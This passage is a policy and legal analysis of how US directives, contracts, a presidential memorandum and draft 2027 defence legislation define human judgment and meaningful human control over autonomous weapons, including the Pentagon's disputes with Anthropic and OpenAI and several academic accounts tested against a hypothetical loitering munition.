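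This is a good objection to measuring oversight by counting button presses, but a weaker one to the word "control", because commanders put their judgment into effect by controlling things. Miller describes an imaginary autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic. Those limits would be both an exercise of judgment and a form of control. Miller suspects that the United States would accept "control" in this sense, while more hesitant states may take the word to require direct control of everything the weapon does. If so, they disagree less about the words than about whether a person has to control each engagement.

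The directive itself uses the disputed word "control". Under the 2012 definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy to track targets or time its fire, provided that "human control is retained" over the decision to select targets. The 2023 version replaces "human control" with "operator control". The department's drafters evidently found the word clear enough when they applied it to one specific decision.

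The other main American argument concerns the word "appropriate". According to the Lieber Institute, the United States holds that the right amount of human judgment varies by system, domain and mission, and even between functions of a single weapon. A defence against drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition circling over a city, because its operators usually have less time to decide and a strike in a city puts more civilians at risk. A rule that required the same human action for both would be too strict for the drone defence or too lax for the munition.

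American delegates also argue that fixed standards would put their forces at a disadvantage against enemies who follow none. This objection applies to any binding minimum, however it is worded, and has little to do with the difference between "judgment" and "control". In March 2026 the United States again rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

### A standard without a minimum

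The directive's key sentence sets no minimum level of human judgment for any weapon or mission, though a standard that varies with the circumstances could still include one. The department that has to comply also decides what level is appropriate. A critic can therefore object that nobody could ever breach the standard. If officials conclude that a single decision before launch is enough for a certain weapon, that decision meets the requirement.

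Miller's related complaint about "meaningful human control" is that ambiguous terms help diplomats reach agreement but have little value as legal obligations. This also applies to "appropriate".

Defenders can reply that the rules on testing and review give the sentence its content. Several of these rules are specific enough to be breached. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get more input from an operator. An interface breaches the rules if trained operators can't readily understand it, and so does a weapon that reaches the second review without the required demonstration. Scharre concludes from the new geographic limit that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

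The reply shows that the directive can be breached, but it doesn't answer most of the objection. The limits on time and area have to match the intentions of commanders and operators, and a commander may intend a long search over a wide area. A weapon that searches for targets across a province for a week could therefore comply, although one with no boundary could not. Most of the testing rules likewise concern whether the weapon does what its users intended. None of them specifies how much a commander must know about the people in the area before forming that intention, or how long an operator must have to think.

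Reviewers could fill the gap by attaching such conditions to their approval. But they don't review the exempt weapons, and the directive doesn't require the department to publish its reasons. The Lieber Institute's article, which is broadly sympathetic to the American approach, warns that the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive" without additions like minimum review protocols and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

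### The loitering munition under the directive

Under the 2023 definitions, the munition that searches a valley for mobile radars is autonomous. In the new glossary, a specific target group means something like a particular formation of tanks, and a general class or type of target, such as mobile radars, does not count. The munition would be semi-autonomous if the operator instead picked out three particular radars on a drone's video feed and sent it after only those. The 2012 version was less clear, so a developer could have argued that "the radars in that valley" were a specific target group chosen by the commander, which would have made the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

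The munition needs both senior reviews because it is an autonomous weapon used to attack. Its limits of 30 minutes and one valley would probably satisfy the rule on time and area, and self-destruction at the end would count as terminating the engagement. The radio link would help the case for approval, though the directive doesn't strictly require one.

The reviewers would then have to decide whether it is appropriate judgment to launch the munition into a valley after checking the intelligence, with an operator able to call off the dive while the link lasts. They could accept this, or they could require approval before each dive near a town, or require the munition to break off when it detects other vehicles close to the radar. The directive's rule on risks to non-targets supports either requirement but does not mandate them.

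If the link fails and a bus then stops beside a radar, a munition without such conditions still dives at the radar. The strike may still meet the standard, because the designers allowed for the judgment that the reviewers thought appropriate and the commander exercised it before launch. However, the reviewers had not seen this valley when they decided what was appropriate, perhaps years earlier and for a whole range of missions.

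Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends on how the department describes its mission. Suppose an uncrewed boat launches the same munition at coastal radars that are guiding missiles towards the boat. The department could then describe the munition as an operator-supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vessel against materiel, and skip the review.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States used some of this language in its international Political Declaration on military AI. Under the February 2023 text, states should ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", when they develop, deploy and use military AI. The November 2023 revision omits "appropriate levels of human judgment" but keeps "appropriate care" and the reference to a "responsible human chain of command and control".

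Under both versions of the declaration, states should train personnel well enough to make "context-informed" judgments about using the systems. The November version adds that training should reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The revision therefore removed a general expectation that people exercise human judgment but strengthened a measure on training. By the test set out earlier, this is a trade, though not clearly an even one, because well-trained people may have no opportunity to use their training.

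The November version of the declaration dropped the nuclear clause without replacing it. The February version had called on states to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This extended the American promise of 2022 to every government that endorsed the declaration and, like that promise, covered early warning as well as the launch order. The American promise remained in place after the clause was dropped. Few of the endorsing governments have nuclear weapons, and dropping the clause may have made the declaration easier to join.

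The declaration was only ever a political promise, so the loss is one of stated expectations.

### Targeting doctrine and software that proposes targets

The 2023 version of the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a program that ranks possible targets for an analyst, even if the analyst passes nearly every suggestion on to a pilot. The Lieber Institute cites reports from Gaza that Israeli operators spent only twenty seconds on each target generated by the Lavender system. A person still launched those strikes, and software like Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

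The human role at that stage is mainly a matter for targeting doctrine, which guides commanders and their staffs in choosing targets, approving them and assessing the results. The main American text is Joint Publication 3-60, which the services' manuals follow. For example, the U.S. Air Force announced in its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) that its targeting publication incorporates updates from the joint one. A new phrase about human judgment in the joint text can therefore spread through the forces without any change to Directive 3000.09.

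Directive 3000.09 already faces revision under a separate 2026 order. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would also direct the Pentagon to extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this extension a "big change". The directive's key sentence would need rewriting, because planning software does not itself use force. Its drafters would have to say what appropriate judgment means for someone reading a list of proposed targets, including how much of the evidence behind each target that person has to see.

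## Rules that define human control by citing another document

Rewriting Directive 3000.09 would also change what some other documents mean, because they define the human role by citing Pentagon policy. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. If a contract requires human control wherever department policy requires it, the contract has no standard of its own, and weakening the policy would weaken the contract's requirement too.

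Suppose a company lets the military use its software in a munition that searches a valley for radars, on condition that a person approves each attack for which department policy requires approval. When the parties sign the contract, the policy requires approval within five kilometres of a town. If the department later changes that distance to one kilometre or ten, the contract will require approval for fewer or more attacks, even though its wording hasn't changed. The company could prevent this by citing the policy of a particular date or by writing five kilometres into the contract.

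Drafters often have good reasons to cite another document. A reference keeps several texts consistent, whereas copies of a rule diverge over time. Citation also lets drafters leave detail to technical standards, as the EU's AI Act does for much of its content. It is riskier when the party bound by the rule also writes the cited document, as the Pentagon does with its directives.

People also cite documents for duties the documents do not contain. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, contradicts this.

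### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026. The policy would require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

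That phrase is itself a reference to the law as a whole. It sets few specific limits on autonomous weapons because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so the Pentagon might argue that a use that breached it was still lawful.

Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its models, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Because this restriction was based on reliability, the company could lift it once models improved, but the Pentagon could not remove it by rewriting a directive.

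The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have that power. Reports had linked Claude to the January operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic asked how the military was using its model, officials reportedly worried that the company might try to block uses it disliked. A commander has good reason not to depend on software that a supplier can withhold halfway through an operation. This is a weaker objection to a limit that both parties agree on beforehand, because a buyer who dislikes the limit can go to another supplier.

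Anthropic's restriction also needed a definition of "fully autonomous". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower categories. The munition in the valley is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but a company might not call it fully autonomous, because an operator can cancel the dive while the radio link works. A restriction that cites no other document doesn't depend on the Pentagon's definitions, but the parties have to write their own.

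On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington denied the company's motion for a stay. In a 21 April update, the Congressional Research Service described the second ruling as undoing the first. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled how much human control a weapon needs.

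The department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about future uses.

### The clause in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. The contract language on the same page is narrower because it bars using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

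The red line has no exceptions, but the contract's ban is narrower in two ways. The word "independently" could allow directing a weapon with some human involvement, and the words after "where" limit the ban to cases in which some other rule already requires human control.

A department policy that requires human control over an autonomous weapon is hard to find. The directive's standard is human judgment, which American diplomats have long distinguished from control. The Congressional Research Service also reads the directive as not requiring manual human "control" of the weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no such policy exists and that the clause forbids nothing.

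OpenAI could reply that "human control" here means whatever human role the directive requires. This is a more natural reading, since the parties presumably meant the clause to have an effect. On this reading, the clause bars only uses that department policy already forbids, but it adds a remedy, because OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates its terms.

The parties amended the agreement on 2 March without changing the weapons clause. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the ban covers commercially acquired personal data. Although this passage opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", it forbids a specific activity, which the weapons clause does only under a condition. OpenAI said the department shared its commitment on surveillance. The Pentagon had less reason to write out a ban on something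 it might want to do later.

OpenAI argued that the military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are adopting them. It also said it signed to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies. It asked the government to offer its competitors the same terms and opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The company also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of their safety software, and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is persuasive once the munition loses its link, because a remote model could no longer guide it. But while the link works, a model in a data centre could in principle choose which radar to hit. The safeguards still probably protect more than the clause does, because they don't depend on the Pentagon's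 wording.

### Whether the contract froze the 2023 rules

OpenAI says a change in policy would not weaken its contract. According to the company, the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and use of its systems must meet those standards "even if those laws or policies change in the future". When asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

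The contract's published wording gives little support to the claim that it freezes the rules on human judgment. It cites the directive with a date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence on verification and testing, but the human-control clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, add that even the dated sentence only describes the directive and doesn't make it part of the contract. This is debatable, since the wording that systems "must undergo" testing looks like a duty. But even if that sentence froze the testing rules, it would not freeze the rules on human judgment.

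Their main argument is that American courts read a reference to the law as including later changes to it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts requiring them to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations, and the Supreme Court took this to include later laws. Parties who want only the law in force at signing to apply can say so in a freezing clause. Such clauses occur mainly in international investment agreements, and their existence suggests that a plain reference doesn't exclude later changes.

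Howard and Versweyveld go further and doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would hold against the US government. They rely partly on *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a couple lost their lifetime rail passes because Congress had since banned free travel. *Mottley* is a weaker parallel because Congress had forbidden what the railway promised, whereas a looser directive would permit the Pentagon to do more. A contract could probably keep a stricter limit on one company's software without stopping anyone from changing the law.

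OpenAI's difficulty therefore comes mostly from how the contract was drafted. The company could have copied a human-control requirement into it in full. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Howard and Versweyveld that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

Three months later the president ordered such a change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The update must be consistent with the policy in section 2 of the memorandum and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

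The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It uses "human oversight" once, in a complaint that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The closest thing to a requirement is that AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to watch how a system runs and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't specify who has to monitor the system, or whether the correction must come before a strike. Section 2 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on matters such as free speech, surveillance and privacy, but not for decisions to use force.

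Section 2 requires AI systems to operate "in accordance with applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". A reader of OpenAI's contract has to consult department policy to find out what human control the contract requires. A revised directive would have to follow the memorandum, which refers back to government policy, so the citations are circular.

Another sentence rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI, along with "associated guidance". This guidance appears to include the 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. If so, the sentence ended that prohibition without mentioning nuclear weapons or human control. The new memorandum also orders a classified annex, which could contain a replacement. The memorandum does not mention the separate document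 that contains the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop.

The memorandum also addresses the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or "materially modify" it, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against section 2, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the targets as companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The memorandum's text is a little narrower, since it covers only repeated conduct.

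OpenAI's technical safeguards may conflict with this rule. The company retains "full discretion" over its safety software, which includes classifiers that help it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If a classifier blocks a request, the company has prevented a use of the system. The arrangement may still comply if the words about government approval apply to the whole list and not just to modifications, but OpenAI would then need the government's approval for safeguards meant to restrict the government's own use.

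The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December the Pentagon had not published a revised directive, so there is no new human-judgment clause to compare with the 2023 one. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported several deadlines for the military's new drone command, but none for a new directive. Congress might learn of a revision before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain it.

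A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would mitigate the risks of any revision that shortens testing or "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement" (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about a new one because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But a munition can reliably hit every radar it finds without anyone having judged whether people nearby might be harmed.

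### Human judgment in the 2027 defence bill

On 4 June, the day before the memorandum, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee then put much of it into its version of the annual defence authorization bill, along with a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House wrote its own provision.

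| Text | Wording on the human role | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons must "allow" commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | Department order |
| House bill | A revised policy must "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" | Instruction to revise policy |
| Senate bill | The department must "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | Duty in statute |

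The Senate bill would make the department ensure that people actually exercise judgment, which is stricter than the directive's requirement that designers give them the opportunity to do so. Under the bill, giving a commander every chance to think would not be enough if the commander approved strikes without thinking.

The bill's other main phrase, which adds less, requires systems to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". "Ultimate" could mean that a person makes the last decision before a strike, or that a person answers for the strike afterwards. The second meaning allows very little control, because an operator can be responsible for a munition that nobody could recall.

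The bill's more specific requirements would do more to prevent that. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, systems must allow human operators to supervise them and include a way to intervene or terminate. They must also have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The munition in the valley might need changes to comply. The directive doesn't strictly require its radio link, but the Senate bill seems to require some means of supervision. It is less clear whether self-destruction after losing the link would be an adequate fail-safe.

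The bill would also prohibit using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The military could still use AI to apply lethal force whenever the level of human judgment is appropriate. The bill would categorically bar the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That prohibition covers only the decision, and the bill leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

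Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Senate text does not address waivers of senior review, so it is also unclear whether these would survive. Existing law requires the department to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days and give the reasons and expected duration. The paper recommends requiring another notice when a waiver runs longer than expected.

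The House bill requires less judgment but is more exact about who is responsible. It calls for procedures to identify the commanders or operators "responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. It also covers software that helps choose targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it includes systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on employing force. However, the phrase "preserve existing" responsibility also relies on a reference, to whatever arrangements exist when the department writes the policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the bill for not strengthening the requirements for human control.

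Neither version was law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, reported that the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate bill had only passed committee, by 18 votes to 9. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number. The final wording could differ from both versions.

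### What a statute would fix

If Congress enacted the Senate provisions, only Congress could repeal them. A president could not order the Pentagon to rewrite them in 90 days, and a later memorandum could not rescind the nuclear prohibition as NSPM-11 appears to have rescinded the 2024 one. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) therefore expect Kelly's provision to override a weaker directive (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Congress could also back the rules by restricting funds for weapons that don't meet them.

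This is true of the specific duties, such as supervision and record-keeping. It is less true of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Senate text does not explain in any detail. Pentagon lawyers would have to interpret the phrase and would probably look to the directive it came from. A revised directive could therefore still change what the statute requires in practice.

The U.S. Congress can avoid this by writing definitions into its bills. Another 2026 bill does so for the term "autonomous weapon system". Instead of citing the directive, it copies out a definition: a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If the Pentagon narrowed its own definition, the bill would still cover the same weapons.

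A detailed statute would be hard to change. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the statute could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it. This would keep the rules current if Congress acted in time, but otherwise the directive would again be the main rule.

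OpenAI's contract refers to "law" as well as department policy. If Howard and Versweyveld are right that such references cover later changes to the cited rules, a stricter statute would tighten the contract without an amendment. But the clause applies only where a rule "requires human control", and the Senate bill's main phrases are "human judgment" and "human responsibility". Unless the bill's fail-safe requirement for manual control counts as requiring human control, the Pentagon could still argue that the new law doesn't trigger the clause.

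## Meaningful human control

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Like the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, the promise did not explain what human control meant. Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and fires based on its own sensors, without asking a human. According to the note, this would be "entirely legal" if the software properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

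Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, pointed out the contradiction a month after Astor's promise. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It thought that having a human set some parameters of the mission was clearly not enough, since a human would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon.

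### What Article 36 asked for

The paper set out three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reason the system proposes a specific object as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive action to initiate the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

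These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need separate consideration. Article 36 (2014) explained that control has to apply to individual attacks because commanders make legal judgments about each one. Human Rights Watch (2013) instead wanted meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions", which sounds stricter, since a single attack can involve several such decisions.

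Article 36's 2014 paper listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" human judgement or involvement as names for the same or similar concepts. At that stage the group evidently cared more about the unit of control than about whether the text used "meaningful" or the American "appropriate".

It also left room for software to make the final choice of target. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discussed sensor-fused weapons, which a commander fires over an area and which strike the first object that matches a programmed profile. That profile might be the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, which a tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander exercises control by choosing where the weapon searches and for how long. Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander should know what else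 the weapon might hit.

### Control before, during and after an attack

Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase, explained it more fully in 2016 with the researcher Heather Roff in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They argued that control during an attack depends on what people do before and after it. Beforehand, designers have to make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and militaries have to train people to use it. During the attack, a commander needs accurate information about the objective, the weapon and the surroundings, and has to act while that information is still relevant. Afterwards, someone must be answerable, and knowing this in advance should make people more careful.

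Their firmest demand is that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order, and that a human must make a legal judgment about each attack at the tactical level. A general's approval of a campaign would therefore not count as the required control over the attacks within it.

The demand for "timely intervention" is looser. The intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-off could be enough.

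Roff and Moyes also explained why requiring weapons to comply with the law would not be enough. The law does not fix how large an area an attack can cover or how long it can last. A military with long-range autonomous weapons could describe a week of strikes across a province as one attack and make one legal judgment about all of them. Roff and Moyes wanted the control requirement to counteract such broad definitions of "attack". But a requirement of control over individual attacks depends on the same term, so it would need its own limits on area and time.

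### A standard drawn from existing weapons

Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 US directive, and Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw its revision, started from weapons already in use. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, pointed out that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had supervised defences that shoot at incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot. They considered human control meaningful in all these cases, and derived three components from them:

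1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

The second component makes Article 36's "adequate" information more specific by requiring enough for a person to judge lawfulness. This makes the standard easier to apply, but a government that thinks it already follows the law would have little to change. Horowitz and Scharre also left open whether control must apply to each attack.

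### Two conditions from philosophy

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes an idea of control from a theory of free will and extends it to processes that include machines. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help may recognize a good reason to go out and still be unable to. The process behind the action does not respond to that reason, so the person lacks the control that moral responsibility requires.

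Their first condition is "tracking". A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a system that meets this condition would detect children at the target and change its behaviour. A good record does not prove that a system meets it. They cite software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A munition could likewise perform perfectly against radars in an empty desert without being able to recognize civilians.

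The second condition is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody has meaningful control.

Under this account, people can exercise control from far away and well in advance, and the relevant reasons can be those of a designer or a legislator. Such control does not guarantee good conduct, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war for military advantage still has meaningful control of it. A treaty based on these conditions would also need separate rules about what people may attack.

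### Strong control by default

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that the requirement for meaningful human control was "little more than an empty box". Their proposal, which they developed in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), requires a person to catch failures before they harm civilians, remain someone a court can hold criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

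To specify how much control this takes, they adapted Sharkey's five levels:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and initiates the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation |

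The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome. Level 3 might be enough when planners have chosen the target and someone only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the weapon's area and time of operation are limited tightly enough that targeting decisions can still be reliably traced to a human.

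The default matters most when states disagree. In the UN talks, a state that dislikes a restriction can block it. Under this scheme, strong control would apply unless a state got the others' consent to relax it. However, states would have to adopt the default first, and the military powers that resist a treaty could stay out.

### The loitering munition under the five accounts

In the valley case, the munition loses its radio link before a bus stops beside one of the radars.

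| Account | Main test | Result for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Adequate information and a positive action for each attack | Doubtful, because after the link fails nobody learns why the software chose a particular radar |
| Roff and Moyes | A human order for each attack, based on information that is still relevant | Probably passes if the search counts as one attack and the intelligence is fresh |
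| Horowitz and Scharre | An informed decision by someone able to judge lawfulness | Passes if the commander knows the valley and the weapon well enough |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The weapon responds to human reasons, and someone understands and answers for it | Fails if the commander wants to spare civilians and the software cannot register the bus |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A human chooses each target unless states have agreed on an exception | Fails |

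The main disagreement is whether a commander's knowledge at launch can cover what happens later. Horowitz and Scharre think it can. They accept "fire and forget" weapons that nobody can recall, provided operators understand how the weapons behave and where they go wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it usually can't. They discuss a real counterpart of this munition, Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy could move a radar next to a school. A 30-minute search is much less risky, but Amoroso and Tamburrini also hesitate over Britain's Brimstone missile, which doesn't loiter, when it looks for targets inside an area its operator has marked.

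The tracking condition gives an odd result when a commander knows that the munition ignores buses and launches it anyway, because destroying the radar matters more to them than the passengers. The munition passes because it does what this commander wants, yet it would fail for a conscientious commander who wrongly believed that it would spare the bus. This makes sense for assigning blame, since the first commander is plainly culpable, but tracking is a poor test for approving a weapon. The two philosophers also allow people to gain control by changing the surroundings, so closing the valley road could help even if the software stayed the same.

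### Is the phrase too vague or too strict?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude". Article 36 replied in *Remarks prepared for the CCW debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015) that some of the states complaining of vagueness also promised that their weapons would always be under human control. Those states should be able to explain how they ensure it. This is a fair answer to them, but it mainly shows that their promises are vague too. Roff and Moyes said that "meaningful" merely marks work that policymakers still have to do. That does not help an officer who has to apply the standard before the work is done.

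A better defence is that the law of war already relies on inexact standards. As Article 36 pointed out, there is no formula for when civilian harm becomes excessive in relation to military advantage, yet commanders have to decide. But they can draw on long experience with that rule, whereas governments have yet to agree on comparable examples of meaningful control.

The opposite complaint is that the phrase requires more control than people have over ordinary weapons. It applies best to the 2014 standards of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

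Article 36 asked only for "adequate" information, which they considered more realistic. The comparison with a thrown rock also overlooks that the thrower has already chosen the target. Being unable to recall a weapon matters more when it will select its target after launch.

Existing practice can also be stricter than the technology requires. The Brimstone missile could find its own targets, but Article 36 noted that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor each strike until impact. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. A standard based on what militaries do would therefore not always be low.

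### Does the law of war already require it?

Article 36 conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack. In 2013, the British government considered those rules sufficient. If a weapon can satisfy all of them, one can fairly ask what an extra requirement would achieve.

Horowitz and Scharre identified three concerns behind meaningful human control: accountability, moral responsibility and safety. The American Patriot air defence system illustrated the safety concern in 2003, when it mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. An autonomous weapon can likewise be lawful when it works properly and dangerous when it fails, and it may repeat a mistake against many targets before anyone stops it.

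Roff and Moyes argued that the law implies human control even if it doesn't mention it. Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they inferred that its drafters expected humans to judge one attack at a time. The British doctrine note took a different view. The objection weakens the claim that states already have this duty more than it weakens the case for creating it. If Roff and Moyes are right, states would lose little by writing the requirement down, and if they are wrong, a new rule could fill the gap in the law.

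### Button presses and Roff's warning

In 2024 Roff returned to the phrase in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Roff complains that academics, politicians and campaigners had come to read meaningful human control as physical control of a weapon, and says it always meant processes and rules that humans create. No one has ever had complete physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether an arrow or a nuclear missile. Roff also thinks the mistake can result in deaths, since it leads people to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous system just because a human fired the mortar.

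The early texts mostly support Roff. In 2013 Article 36 was already citing a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on as an example of control that is not meaningful. Article 36 (2015) told British members of Parliament that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. But a positive action by an operator was one of Article 36's three original requirements, and Roff's own 2016 paper required a human order for each attack. So people who think a human must act before every attack have not misread the phrase, but they would be wrong to think that the act is sufficient or that each shot needs one.

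Roff also argues that meaningful human control and the American standard of appropriate human judgment are essentially the same, since both leave the legal duties with people. This may be true of the law behind them, but the wording differs. The 2013 and 2016 accounts both depend on treating attacks individually, while the key sentence of the US directive does not mention individual attacks.

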